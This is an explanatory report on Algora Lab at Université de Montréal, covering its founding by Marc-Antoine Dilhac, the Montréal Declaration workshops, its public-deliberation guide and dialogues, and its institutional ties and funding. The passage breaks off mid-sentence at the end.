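# Algora Lab at Université de Montréal: founding, mission and institutional ties

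## Who founded Algora Lab, and what did it grow out of?

Algora Lab is an interdisciplinary laboratory at Université de Montréal that studies the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and organises public discussions about how to govern it. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac founded it in 2019, according to *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile from Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, where he is an associate academic member. He directed the lab in 2020, when it ran international workshops for UNESCO, and the organisers of DeepFest, a technology conference, still introduced him as its director in March 2024 in their own *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*.

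There is little evidence for the founding year. The profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which leads Canada's national AI research strategy, also gives 2019, but in nearly the same words as Mila's profile, so both probably draw on one biography. No charter or university announcement seems to be public. Dilhac began a talk on research ethics on 24 October 2019 by declaring his affiliations. His slides, *Enjeux de l’éthique de la recherche en innovation numérique* (Dilhac, 2019), list an ethics centre, Mila, an observatory on AI's social impacts and a federal advisory committee, but not Algora Lab. He may have seen no need to declare his own group, or it may not have existed yet. The lab's earliest dated text is a toolkit for running deliberations (Algora Lab, 2020), which the team signed in Montréal on 23 June 2020.

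### Three ways to involve the public

The lab's vocabulary needs some care, because everyday speech runs its main terms together. Dilhac, Mai and colleagues, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide for people who want to hold their own discussions, separate three ways of involving citizens. The French edition, *Penser l’intelligence artificielle responsable*, has the same three definitions:

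- Consultation means gathering opinions that people have already formed on a set topic, in order to improve a decision.
- Deliberation is a reasoned exchange of arguments with a collective decision in view. Participants should learn something and may change their minds. They need not reach consensus, but they should find common directions and understand why they differ on the rest.
- Co-construction brings citizens into the whole process of devising and making something, alongside the other people with a stake in it.

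Suppose a city is considering reserving lanes for self-driving cars. In a consultation, it asks residents whether they like the plan and what worries them. In a deliberation, cyclists, drivers and engineers debate the plan together, and a cyclist may change their mind. In a co-construction, residents join before there is a plan, help decide whether the city needs the lanes at all, and stay involved to write the rules.

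### Dilhac before the lab

Dilhac came to AI from political philosophy. He earned his doctorate at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and won a Banting postdoctoral fellowship in 2011. In 2013 he became director of ethics and politics at the Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ), an ethics research centre at Université de Montréal, according to the OECD's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. An older Mila biography lists two books by him on the politics of toleration and inclusion, from 2013 and 2014.

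Much of this work concerns people who disagree deeply but must live under common rules. CIFAR lists his interests as including secularism, reasonable accommodation (adjusting general rules for minorities) and public reason, the idea that political decisions need reasons that citizens with different convictions can accept. He held the Canada Research Chair in Public Ethics and Political Theory from 2014 to 2019. In 2019 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and Mila lists that post as running until 2024.

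The change of subject seems smaller because the first chair's title included "public ethics". In their guide, Dilhac and his co-authors class AI ethics as part of public ethics, which they define as ethics applied to controversies that need a solution acceptable to people who disagree. That definition would fit a dispute over secularism equally well.

### The Montréal Declaration, 2017–2018

Before founding the lab, Dilhac had tried out large-scale public deliberation on AI. On 2 and 3 November 2017, the university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, brought experts from computer science, the humanities and the social sciences to a forum in Montréal. At its close, the organisers presented a preliminary declaration with seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac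 and Abrassart, 2018), the fullest account of what followed, names nine people who wrote the preliminary text, including Dilhac, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American philosopher Peter Railton. They kept it simple and uncontroversial to leave the public room to interpret and complete it.

Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor in the university's School of Design, led the citizen workshops, according to the project's website, Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI. The two also led the analysis and the recommendations with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health. Abrassart co-directed a design group called Lab Ville Prospective. The workshops' most distinctive feature, the use of stories about the near future, came from that group, which Dilhac and Abrassart credit for their diagram of the foresight method.

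A workshop was either a three-hour "citizen café" in a public library or a full day at a larger venue, such as the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City. The full-day workshops put more emphasis on bringing together experts, unions, companies and citizens. Each session opened with a short lesson on AI and its ethical issues. Groups of five to eight people, with a facilitator, then discussed a story set in 2025 about schools, health care, justice, work or the "smart city". Each participant wrote the ethical issues they saw on sticky notes, and the group debated them and chose three priorities. The group then worked backwards from 2025 to propose measures for 2018 to 2020. Finally, it wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing the launch of one measure, an exercise meant to make people think about who would have to organise what.

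Dilhac and Abrassart set four conditions for discussions of this kind: a mixed group, reliable information beforehand, moderation, and many small sessions instead of one big one. Moderation involved both a chair and unexpected events written into the stories. Groups that start out wary of a technology tend to become hostile to it as they talk, and the organisers hoped the events would interrupt this. Ethicists were there to clarify the issues and point out faulty arguments, but had no authority to settle the question.

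The proposals did not always follow directly from the concerns participants raised. In one health story, an elderly woman with dementia stays at home with a robot that prepares her pills, and her family can look up everything she says to it. The group asked whether she would want her relatives to know so much, and whether the robot relieved family and medical staff of their responsibilities. But the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI gives, as an example of that group's proposals, that research programmes should support open-source algorithms, which would cut costs and make the systems more transparent.

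Attendance is usually given as more than 500 people in about fifteen workshops. The interim report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), already gave both numbers in June 2018, for three months of work. Dilhac and Abrassart repeat them in their later account, once for three months and once for the whole period from February to October. Either the autumn sessions come on top of the 500 or nobody updated the count. The participants were not a cross-section of Québec, since a large majority had studied beyond secondary school and were between 19 and 34. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but the chart showing this covers only 227 people.

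Smaller events reached some people the main workshops missed. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran looser two-hour cafés outside the libraries. At the Maison d'Haïti in April 2018, secondary-school students and retired people discussed a story about a smart refrigerator and ended up talking about how cooking, with its "touch of love", bonds people. Dilhac and Abrassart report that no other consultation on the same story had raised this point.

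### From sticky notes to ten principles

Students and professionals took notes at the workshops, and the project team counted how many tables had put each principle among their priorities. Responsibility came first, followed by autonomy and privacy. Committees of researchers and professionals then developed the tables' proposals before publication. The organisers also drew on an online questionnaire, written submissions and expert round tables. Voarino, Abrassart and Vézy report that an autumn round added new proposals and supported some from the winter. Abrassart, Dilhac and Voarino wrote the final policy recommendations.

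Dilhac and Abrassart say the committees stayed faithful to what the workshops had proposed. They also say that the Declaration is not a transcript of the workshops, and that there is no formula for choosing principles. The drafters weighed what people had expressed against the need for coverage, balance and coherence. The final text has ten principles, in no order of importance, with about sixty sub-principles under them.

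| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Well-being | AI should increase the well-being of all sentient beings |
| Autonomy | AI should respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives |
| Privacy and intimacy | AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on private life |
| Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds between people and between generations |
| Democratic participation | People must be able to understand, debate and control AI systems |
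| Equity | AI should contribute to a just and equitable society |
| Inclusion of diversity | AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or narrow people's choice of how to live |
| Prudence | Developers must anticipate harmful consequences and act to avoid them |
| Responsibility | AI must not weaken human responsibility for decisions |
| Sustainable development | AI development and use must ensure strong environmental sustainability |

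Comparing this list with the interim report suggests that the public workshops very likely changed the text. In June 2018 the team listed five themes from the discussions that might become new principles: diversity, equity, prudence, transparency and the environment. All except transparency did, and transparency became part of democratic participation, which requires that AI systems be intelligible. Knowledge, one of the original seven values, lost its separate heading, and solidarity appeared although it was not among the original values or the five themes. It is harder to judge how much the workshops changed the text, because the people who ran the process also summarised the discussions and drafted the result.

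Calling this "co-construction" overstates the citizens' role, by the definition in the lab's later guide. Nine experts chose the starting values before citizens joined, and experts wrote the final version, so it was closer to a citizen deliberation in the middle of an expert drafting process.

### One table, eight citizens and a self-driving car

Dilhac and Abrassart follow one library group from start to finish. Its eight members were interested in new technology and travelled with their families on foot or by bicycle. In their story, Montréal has its first self-driving cars in 2025. The cars run at 50 km/h in lanes behind barriers and 25 km/h elsewhere. Pedestrians and cyclists protest by disrupting the lanes, which they can do safely because the cars' software is set to protect people outside the vehicle.

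The sticky notes ranged widely. Would people become too dependent on the cars? Could someone trace everybody's journeys? Would only the better-off enjoy smooth traffic? One participant asked about hacking a whole fleet, and the group proposed security as an extra principle, since the preliminary declaration had none. After about 45 minutes they voted with coloured stickers and settled on three concerns:

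- Security: a central system that keeps traffic flowing is also easier to attack.
- Justice: the cars' settings might differ by social class, with one route for poor districts and "VIP" settings for others.
- Well-being and autonomy: people might lose spontaneity and freedom of movement while the system tracks where they are.

Dilhac and Abrassart present three of the group's six proposals: training in shared vigilance, modelled on the driving licence; a committee of different interests with real power to decide on incidents and injustices; and a review of the city's plan during the transition. For their front page, dated 13 March 2020, the eight members combined these into a "first workshop on autonomous mobility literacy", a programme in Québec's public libraries that would cover the rules, sharing the street, tuning the algorithms and how to join the city's committee.

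Dilhac and Abrassart value the case because the Montréal group discussed who should get to use the street, rather than whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, the usual question and the one people answer in the Moral Machine, a well-known experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a fair point, but the organisers had steered the group towards that topic by choosing a scenario about road space to get away from the crash dilemma.

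The organisers then considered the library programme alongside many ideas from other tables. Across all the tables, they found agreement on legal provisions, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI. Two of the group's three proposals fit under those areas of agreement. Digital literacy became one of four priority areas for the recommendations, but security did not become a separate principle.

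### What passed to the lab

The lab's clearest inheritance from the Montréal Declaration is its co-construction method. The 2020 workshops for UNESCO used this method, according to Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI's *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*. In *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), members of the lab's team describe the same use of future scenarios and call the Declaration one of the few AI ethics texts that had drawn on citizens' views.

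Several people also moved from the Declaration to the lab. Nathalie Voarino, the Declaration's scientific coordinator, co-wrote the lab's guide and lists Algora Lab as an affiliation there. Noiseau, who had run the cafés, also lists the lab as an affiliation in the guide. Vincent Mai, a doctoral student in robotics, worked on the Declaration's editing team and later with the lab on "deliberative ethics for digital innovation", according to the arts centre Ada X's *Vincent Mai*. Abrassart, who had led the workshops, is not in the guide's credits.

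*La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* sets out three aims: to draw up an ethical framework, to steer the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international space for dialogue. The lab's work on deliberation is closest to the third aim. In 2018, Dilhac and Abrassart wrote that the work should continue in a lasting institution and that they intended to produce a reusable facilitation kit. Two years later, a lab under Dilhac's direction issued a toolkit that its authors meant to adapt to other countries and cultures.

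The sequence of events suggests that Dilhac set up the lab to answer the call for a lasting institution, but none of these documents states this. Mila and CIFAR describe the lab's purpose as advancing research on AI ethics and developing a deliberative approach to governing AI, and neither connects its founding to the Declaration. Obvia, the Quebec-based observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, where Dilhac co-directed work on deliberation, would fit the call just as well. The new CIFAR chair also dates from 2019 and may have prompted the lab's founding. Dilhac's thinking that year at least suggests continuity of ideas. In his October talk, he argued that approval by an ethics committee is not enough for research on digital technology, and that researchers should also involve members of the public with no link to the project, through workshops or a standing citizens'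 panel.

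## What is the lab for, and why does it put AI ethics to public deliberation?

Algora Lab "develops a deliberative ethics of AI and digital innovation", according to *Algora Lab*, an undated entry in an online directory of AI organisations. The wording probably comes from the lab itself, because the arts centre Ada X used almost the same phrase for Vincent Mai's work with the lab, and the two are unlikely to have chosen it independently. Mila's profile of Dilhac uses the plainer phrase "deliberative approach".

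The lab's publications support reading "deliberative ethics" as the view that rules for AI gain part of their authority from the public discussion that produced them. This is a stronger claim than the widely accepted idea that people should talk about ethics.

The team explains its purpose in the introduction to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, its guide for deliberation. Companies, governments and international bodies have already published many principles for AI, the team writes, but someone still has to put them into practice in particular fields, such as education and health. The team adds that citizens should have more say in the guidelines, and that they need to understand digital technology well enough to take part. It bases all this on "confidence in people’s ability to design their future".

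### Why principles are not enough

The lab's most developed argument for deliberation is in a 2021 article by Noiseau and colleagues on the UNESCO dialogue, the workshops on UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics. They start from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, which found that AI ethics guidelines largely agree on certain principles but differ in how they interpret and apply them. Noiseau and colleagues call the differences slight, which weakens their own case, because citizens would have less to discuss if everybody already understood justice in the same way. The guide puts the point more strongly, stating that principles can be abstract and that people around the world do not always define them alike.

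Noiseau and colleagues understand ethics both as a set of norms and as a shared way of living that aims at a common good. On this view, an international committee can write norms but cannot settle alone how they fit the life of a particular society. They propose deliberation as the way to establish the same principles in different places. Citing the management scholars Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, they argue that it brings in knowledge that experts lack and makes the resulting rules more legitimate.

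A story in *Pensar la intel·ligència artificial responsable* (2020), the Catalan edition of the guide by Dilhac, Mai and colleagues, illustrates the point about knowledge. During a pandemic, a mobile app rates everyone's risk of infection. Hakim, who delivers groceries for a supermarket chain, injures an ankle at work and goes to hospital. The app rates Hakim as high-risk because of all the people Hakim met on delivery rounds, and the hospital sends Hakim home. An epidemiologist can estimate how likely a courier is to carry the virus. But couriers may well see things the epidemiologist misses about whether it is fair to turn someone away for a risk they ran while supplying people who stayed at home.

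The guide says that deliberation gives decisions a legitimacy that experts' decisions often lack, but only if many people of very different kinds take part. This makes legitimacy much harder to achieve than new knowledge. Eight people in a library can tell experts something new, but nobody has authorised those eight to decide for the rest of the city. Noiseau and colleagues do not explain when a workshop would be better than an elected council at making local decisions.

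Most of the theory behind the argument comes from European writing on democracy. Noiseau and colleagues take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a collective decision should emerge from people's agreements and disagreements and the reasons behind them. They cite the French political theorist Bernard Manin for the claim that discussion informs people's preferences and can change them. They draw on the French political scientist Loïc Blondiaux to distinguish deliberation from consultation, and on his work with Yves Sintomer for the belief that everyone should be able to take part in decisions about their common life. The point that deliberation is valuable in itself, as well as a means to better decisions, comes from the philosopher Charles Girard.

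They also borrow Rousseau's distinction between people's real and apparent interests, and say that deliberation helps decisions reflect the real ones. This step is weaker, because a participant who changes their mind may have learnt something or may have given in to a more confident neighbour, and the workshop's result looks the same in both cases.

### A guide for holding the discussion

The guide is meant for teachers, community representatives, administrators and other citizens. It exists in at least two versions. The Catalan edition is dated June 2020, like the toolkit, and includes six stories to discuss. The English and French editions are undated and have the ten principles of the Montréal Declaration instead of the stories. They are probably later, because their introduction still refers readers to case studies that are missing.

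Each version has three parts, the first of which explains AI to beginners. An algorithm is like a recipe, which turns ingredients into a dish by fixed steps. In machine learning, developers give the computer examples, and it derives the steps from them. If its examples show only black cats from the front, it will not recognize a white cat photographed from above.

The middle part, on ethics, covers six concerns: privacy, freedom of choice, discrimination, decisions that nobody can explain, the automation of work and damage to the environment. The earlier lesson about cats also applies to medicine, where a system that has learnt to detect skin cancer only on light skin will be less reliable on dark skin. The text then lists ways to turn principles into action, from laws and audits to training and technical fixes.

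The last part explains why and how to deliberate, and has three rules for discussion:

- Participants are equal and owe each other respect.
- Nobody may exclude an opinion held in good faith without discussing it.
- People must support their opinions with arguments, and the exchange of arguments must be public.

The six stories in the 2020 edition each describe a conflict between values and leave the solution open.

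| Topic | Story |
|---|---|
| Hiring | A company wants a diverse staff and uses an algorithm to limit human bias. The algorithm learns from past hires and picks only men for interview. |
| Health data | An insurer gives Elias a smartwatch and a health app. When Elias falls ill, the insurer refuses to pay, pointing to takeaway pizzas and three gym visits in two years. |
| Schools | A language programme replaces the English teacher. Headbands record what pupils say and write, and the data count towards their final assessment. |
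| Pandemic | A hospital turns Hakim away because of an app's risk score. |
| Climate | Mei and Pablo want a "smart" ecological house until a friend mentions the mining, waste and energy use behind its devices. |
| Disinformation | Sofia reads an article claiming that the Earth is a cube. Her social network offers her more, and a week later she is sending them to a friend. |

Dropping these stories from the other editions was a loss. The team's main complaint about principles is that they are too abstract, yet the English guide gives organisers ten principles and no situation to try them on. The Catalan edition also shows little of the promised adaptation to other cultures. It looks more like a direct translation, because Sofia's fake-news website still has a French name.

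The English edition has some errors too. In the French text, *Penser l'intelligence artificielle responsable*, the definition of public ethics refers to people who disagree with one another. The English says the solution to a controversy must be acceptable to "the individuals who disagree with it", which is close to a contradiction. The English also uses "ethical AI", a kind of product, where the French has "the ethics of AI", a field of study.

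Every edition of the guide gives an outdated account of what AI cannot do. The guide states that AI can perform only the specific tasks for which people designed it, and that the most advanced systems are far from a general AI that could play chess, drive a car and recognise tumours. A single general-purpose model can now write, program, translate, interpret images and solve mathematical problems, without a separate design for each. Carl-Maria Mörch, who co-wrote the guide, had already moved away from the guide's position in slides for psychologists. Mörch (2025) wrote that general AI had not arrived, but that rapid advances had led some experts to think it was getting closer.

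Some of the guide's examples are also dated. Its example of machine-written content is a newspaper report on a sports result, and the algorithm in Sofia's story only recommends articles. A group that relied on the guide today would probably underestimate how much there is to regulate.

### The case against deliberation

Noiseau and colleagues spend much of their article on objections to their own method. Some critics say deliberation takes the politics out of a dispute, because public exercises on technology drift towards the most efficient means and away from the ends. Blondiaux, whom the team also cites in support of deliberation, wrote of an "instrument of depoliticisation" that serves a neoliberal project. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that the search for consensus suppresses political conflict, and that the result reflects the dominant ideology.

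Their example, taken from Brice Laurent and Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, is a consultation on nanotechnology. One participant maintained that the technology's only purpose was to control living things for private profit, and would not listen to opposing arguments. The organisers eventually excluded this person and blamed the episode on a recruitment failure.

The lab's own rules would have protected the participant only in part. They would have required the group to discuss the opinion, but also required the participant to exchange arguments, which the participant refused to do. According to the guide, a group also needs common goals and interests to reason well together. Critics of consensus such as Mouffe would reply that people in politics often lack these.

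In the UNESCO dialogue, the team encouraged facilitators to report any positions that remained irreconcilable, though most workshops reached agreement. Noiseau and colleagues believe the instruction kept minority views from disappearing. It is a sensible practice, since people drafting a policy learn more from an honest disagreement than from a forced compromise. But it does little to address Mouffe's objection, because facilitators can record only the disagreements that come up, and UNESCO's draft and fields of work had largely fixed the topics beforehand.

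A related worry is that deliberation lends respectability to technology that others have already decided to introduce. Noiseau and colleagues cite Barbin's 2017 thesis on democracy and technology for the idea that capitalism must give citizens moral reasons to keep supporting its projects. This is awkward for the lab, which claims legitimacy as one of deliberation's two benefits. Whether that legitimacy is deserved depends on whether participants can still change or stop the project.

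The guide's stories give some grounds for the worry. In five of the six, the AI system is already in use, and only Mei and Pablo can still decide to do without one. A group could still demand that the school bring back its English teacher, and the guide's list of possible measures includes laws. But when a story begins with a working system, it is easier to suggest adjustments than to ask whether anyone needs it. Neither separate workshops nor a record of dissent would solve this. Indigenous participants in the UNESCO dialogue raised a similar complaint about the process itself.

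Noiseau and colleagues cite feminist critics, including the American philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser, who argue that deliberation favours impartiality over a particular point of view, rational argument over lived experience, and general claims over recognition of people's specific social situations. The guide's third rule is open to this criticism. Someone who describes what it was like to be refused a job by an algorithm has said something important, but may not have offered an argument, which the guide defines as reasoning that proves or justifies a claim.

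The team says that its separate workshops for some groups widened the idea of a "reasonable argument". This is plausible, since the looser discussion at the Maison d'Haïti in 2018 produced a point about cooking and affection that other groups had missed. But Noiseau and colleagues give no example of a contribution that a separate workshop accepted and a mixed one would have rejected, and the rule in the guide stayed the same. The stories probably help more, because they let people start with a person's situation instead of a general claim.

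Even under fair rules, some people speak more than others and get more credit for what they say. Noiseau and colleagues note that women tend to speak less than men, and they cite the philosopher Amandine Catala on epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers, for instance by not taking their word seriously. In response, the team organised separate workshops, including two for women, also open to non-binary people, and others for young people. It also supported one for Mi'kmaq participants, members of an Indigenous people in Canada, and another for Indigenous people from several countries.

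This is the team's best reply, because it changed who took part. According to Noiseau and colleagues, these groups raised their own issues and contributed their own knowledge. But most workshops were mixed, and the article has no figures on who spoke in them. The lab's team also wrote the final report, so it still had to decide how much weight to give each group's views.

### Research outside the workshops

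The lab's other research is less deliberative than its mission suggests. Mörch's work on mental health is the clearest example. *Canada Protocol* (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2019) presents a checklist of 38 ethical questions for anyone designing or introducing AI in mental health care or suicide prevention. The checklist is based on more than 40 reports on AI ethics, as well as professional guidelines and key studies.

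Mörch, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) used the checklist in advice for the COVID-19 pandemic, *Recommandations pratiques pour une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle en santé mentale*. Mörch signed as a member of Algora Lab, and Dilhac was a co-author. According to Mila's summary, the document contains four fictional but realistic cases. Each comes with possible ethical problems, steps to take, practical resources and some of the legal issues. The cases resemble those in the deliberation guide but are for developers, researchers and entrepreneurs.

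CIFAR also lists a 2021 literature review on AI and ethics in dentistry, with Mörch as first author. *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, a report by Lyse Langlois and others listed on Dilhac's Mila page, uses the Montréal Declaration's method to argue for ethical reflection at every stage of AI development. It is closer to the lab's ideas than the dentistry review, but Mila does not present it as the lab's work. The lab seems to have published nothing under its own name in 2025 or 2026.

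## How is the lab tied to Mila, Obvia and the ethics centre, and who staffs and funds it?

Algora Lab belongs to Université de Montréal. Most of its ties to other institutions come from Dilhac's positions there, some of which led to joint projects with the lab. No formal agreement between the lab and any of these institutions seems to be public, although the larger projects may well have needed one.

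| Institution | Personal posts | Joint work with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | Dilhac is an associate academic member; Vincent Mai gave Mila as an affiliation | UNESCO dialogue, 2020 |
| Obvia | Dilhac became co-director of deliberation; six other lab members gave Obvia as an affiliation | Deliberation guide |
| CRÉ | Dilhac became director of its ethics and politics group | None documented |
| CIFAR | Dilhac received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Deliberation guide; Canadian dialogue, 2021 |
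| Federal Advisory Council on AI | Dilhac sat on the council and co-chaired its Public Awareness Working Group | Canadian dialogue, 2021 |

### Mila and the UNESCO dialogue

Mila is a non-profit machine-learning research institute and one of three national institutes in Canada's AI strategy, with Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Dilhac's membership in Mila is personal and does not make the lab part of the institute. Mila's July 2020 announcement, *Global consultation on AI ethics*, describes the lab as Mila's "partner" and as "an ethics laboratory attached to Université de Montréal". Mai, the robotics student, listed both Mila and the lab in the deliberation guide and in the 2021 article on the UNESCO dialogue.

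The UNESCO dialogue was more fully a joint project. Mila announced that it and the lab would coordinate the workshops, train the participants and write the report for UNESCO's experts. Accounts differ slightly on who was in charge. Noiseau and colleagues write that the task fell to the Algora Lab team, though their abstract credits both organisations. In the July announcement, Dilhac described the lab and the university as the organisers, "in conjunction with Mila". Algora Lab's notice from that October, *ODAI UNESCO* (2020), credits the lab and Mila with the workshops but names only the lab's team as presenting the results to the public.

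The lab probably did most of the work on deliberation, with Mila contributing money, administration and a better-known name. The 2021 article lists the lab as an affiliation for all seven authors, and also lists Mila for only Dilhac and Mai.

### One team, two names at Obvia

Obvia is a research network that the Fonds de recherche du Québec initiated in 2019 and Université Laval leads on behalf of 19 universities and colleges (Obvia, 2024). Its website, *The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies*, puts its membership at more than 240 researchers. Dilhac held a post in the "Deliberation function", Obvia's name for its work on public discussion. The OECD's profile of Dilhac calls him the function's director, while Mila and CIFAR call him co-director.

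The joint product of Obvia and the lab is the deliberation guide *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which Obvia's page credits to the Deliberation function and Algora Lab, in partnership with CIFAR. The two were probably a single team, since seven of the eight contributors list both Obvia and the lab. The eighth, Mai, lists the lab and Mila. Only the Algora Lab team signed the introduction.

Six of those seven people also wrote the 2021 article, in which none of them mentions Obvia. They seem to have used whichever affiliation suited the project, which makes it hard to separate the lab's output from Obvia's.

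### The ethics centre

The link to the CRÉ is older than the lab and looks purely personal. In their 2018 credits, Dilhac and Abrassart describe Dilhac as director of an "axe", or research theme, at the centre. Abrassart was also a member, so the centre was more closely connected to the people behind the Montréal Declaration than to the later lab.

There is no sign that the CRÉ has ever hosted or funded Algora Lab. It is not among the funders of the guide or the UNESCO dialogue, and no one, including Dilhac, lists it as an affiliation in the guide or the 2021 article. The centre is still active. In December 2025, *Fellowship for visiting researchers* (Giroux, 2025) invited professors on sabbatical to apply for the 2026–27 academic year.

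### CIFAR and the federal council

CIFAR is a charity supported by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. Its main tie to the lab is Dilhac's chair, a personal award. Mila also had a part in the award, because the national institutes nominate candidates and international reviewers assess them (Davidson, 2019, *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*). Dilhac was the only one of the 34 new chairs from a philosophy department.

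The chair was announced on 9 December 2019, so if it prompted Dilhac to found the lab that year, he either knew about the award beforehand or set up the lab within about three weeks.

The Canadian government created its Advisory Council on AI in 2019 to find opportunities for economic growth while promoting an ethical approach. A year later the council started the Public Awareness Working Group. Dilhac, of Algora Lab, co-chaired it, at first with Catherine Riddell, who was then CIFAR's vice-president for strategic communications. The group organised the Canadian dialogue in partnership with CIFAR and Algora Lab, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

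The lab influenced the wording of that federal report, which defines deliberation almost word for word as the lab's guide does. The report also uses the guide's plain-language definition of AI, with a footnote that dates the guide to 2021.

### Members in 2020 and 2021

The guide and the 2021 article together name eight members, including Dilhac. All eight list Université de Montréal and Algora Lab as affiliations, so the table gives only their other ones.

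| Member | In the guide | In the 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Marc-Antoine Dilhac | Obvia, Mila, CIFAR chair | Mila |
| Pauline Noiseau | Obvia | None |
| Camylle Lanteigne | Obvia | Concordia University |
| Lucia Flores Echaiz | Obvia | Université du Québec à Montréal |
| Fatima Gabriela Gomez Salazar | Obvia | None |
| Vincent Mai | Mila | Mila |
| Carl-Maria Mörch | Obvia | Université du Québec à Montréal; FARI, Université Libre de Bruxelles |
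| Nathalie Voarino | Obvia | Not an author |

These lists do not show how many people the lab employed. Some members may have been students, and those also affiliated with a second university may have had their main post there.

Mörch went on to FARI, a Brussels institute for AI and the common good, and by May 2021 was already listing both FARI and the lab as affiliations. The lab and its partners don't seem to have published where the others went.

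The lab was small for the projects it took on. The federal report's acknowledgements list 36 facilitators and notetakers for the Canadian dialogue, but none of the lab's eight members. Members may have planned the workshops or written the materials instead. In January 2026, Mila listed one unnamed research intern under Dilhac's name, without linking the position to the lab.

### Project grants and a research chair

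Algora Lab has not published a core budget. The known money went to particular projects, and only one grant has a figure attached.

In July 2020 the Quebec government granted Mila $65,000 for the UNESCO dialogue, with $35,000 from the international relations ministry and $30,000 from the Fonds de recherche du Québec. The Canadian Commission for UNESCO acted as an intermediary. Mila's announcement does not include how much it passed on to the lab. At the time, Mila and the lab planned about 60 workshops in 25 countries, so the grant came to roughly $1,100 per workshop, and it also had to help cover training and the final report. Noiseau and colleagues also credit the federal government and Mila with financial support, but they give no amounts.

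The guide credits two provincial funders, the Quebec government and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, and three federal ones, the Canadian government, the National Research Council and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Again, it gives no amounts. CIFAR is not on the list, although Obvia names it as a partner, so it may have contributed something other than money. Some of the funding probably paid the illustrator, graphic designer and translator named in the guide's credits. The lab's share of the funding for the Canadian dialogue does not seem to be public.

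Dilhac's chair may have been worth far more than the Quebec grant. CIFAR promised each chair five years of funding but did not publish individual amounts. According to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs at Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, the first 29 chairs, named a year before Dilhac, shared $30 million for a personal stipend and research costs such as students' salaries and equipment. McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* gives the same totals. The average is just over $1 million per chair. By December 2019 the programme had $86.5 million and 80 chairs, which gives a similar average.

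An average chair award would have been about fifteen times the Quebec grant, though a philosopher may have received less than a researcher who needs robots or large computers. It is also unclear how much of the award Dilhac spent on the lab. The Logic (2026) describes the chairs as helping institutes and universities pay for faculty members and their labs, so some of the money could well have gone to the lab. If so, the lab's steadiest income depended on one person's fixed-term award.

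### What the overlap means for independence

Dilhac's many posts gave the new lab unusual reach. Within about two years of its founding, its team of eight had run workshops for UNESCO and become a partner in a national dialogue. The lab would probably have struggled to get either role without its connections to Mila, CIFAR and the council.

But the same posts often gave Dilhac overlapping roles in the same project. In the Canadian dialogue, he co-chaired the group that organised the workshops, directed a lab that helped deliver them and co-signed the foreword to the report on the results. That report recommended more public dialogues and ten years of funding to make public engagement on AI more inclusive. It also recommended promoting a "Canadian model" of responsible AI abroad, and its examples of that model included the Montréal Declaration, Dilhac's earlier project. The working group asked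 the council to let it continue, and the council agreed. Dilhac belonged to both, and it is unclear whether he took part in the council's decision.

The report's membership list gives Dilhac's posts at the lab and Mila, so an attentive reader can see the conflict of interest. The recommendations may be right, but they would be more convincing if someone with no stake in further dialogues had reviewed the workshops and reached the same conclusions.

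The partners' aims are another difficulty. Mila's mission includes the growth of AI. The working group's mandate was to raise public awareness and "foster trust in AI", and its co-chairs noted that adoption depends on public trust. A lab with such partners can still ask whether a particular system should exist, but it has less reason to. This partly supports the criticism that deliberation makes technology respectable after others have decided to introduce it.

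The working group saw the danger of "manufacturing approval of AI". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada rejects that aim and presents the purpose of awareness as empowering people to share their views. The best evidence of the lab's independence is that its own team reported criticism that a team wanting only to please its partners would probably have left out. Noiseau and colleagues reported that Indigenous participants found UNESCO's consultation tokenistic. The researchers also accepted that this criticism applied to their own process "to a certain extent".

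None of the named funders is a technology company. Facebook sponsored two of the 34 chairs that CIFAR announced in December 2019, but not Dilhac's. The lab therefore looks more independent of industry than of the public institutions that promote AI in Canada.

### Is the lab still active?

Algora Lab looks dormant, although nobody seems to have announced its closure. The latest dated reference to it as active is DeepFest's speaker biography from March 2024. Dilhac is still part of the Montréal research community. *Ethics, EDI and Indigenous Engagement*, from the AI research consortium IVADO, included him in a list of researchers in July 2026. But the list gives people's universities, not their labs, so it doesn't show whether the lab still exists.

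Online profiles are unreliable on Dilhac's current posts. In January 2026 Mila still wrote that he "currently holds" a chair dated 2019–2024. The same profile lists his roles at Obvia and on the federal council in the present tense, and these may be equally out of date. In November 2025 CIFAR's profile still called him a chair, gave 2019 as the year of appointment and listed no renewal. The French version has "Nouveau mandat – 2019" ("new term – 2019"), which, given the date, is much more likely to be a translation of "appointed" than a sign of renewal.

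CIFAR's announcements of renewed chairs are better evidence:

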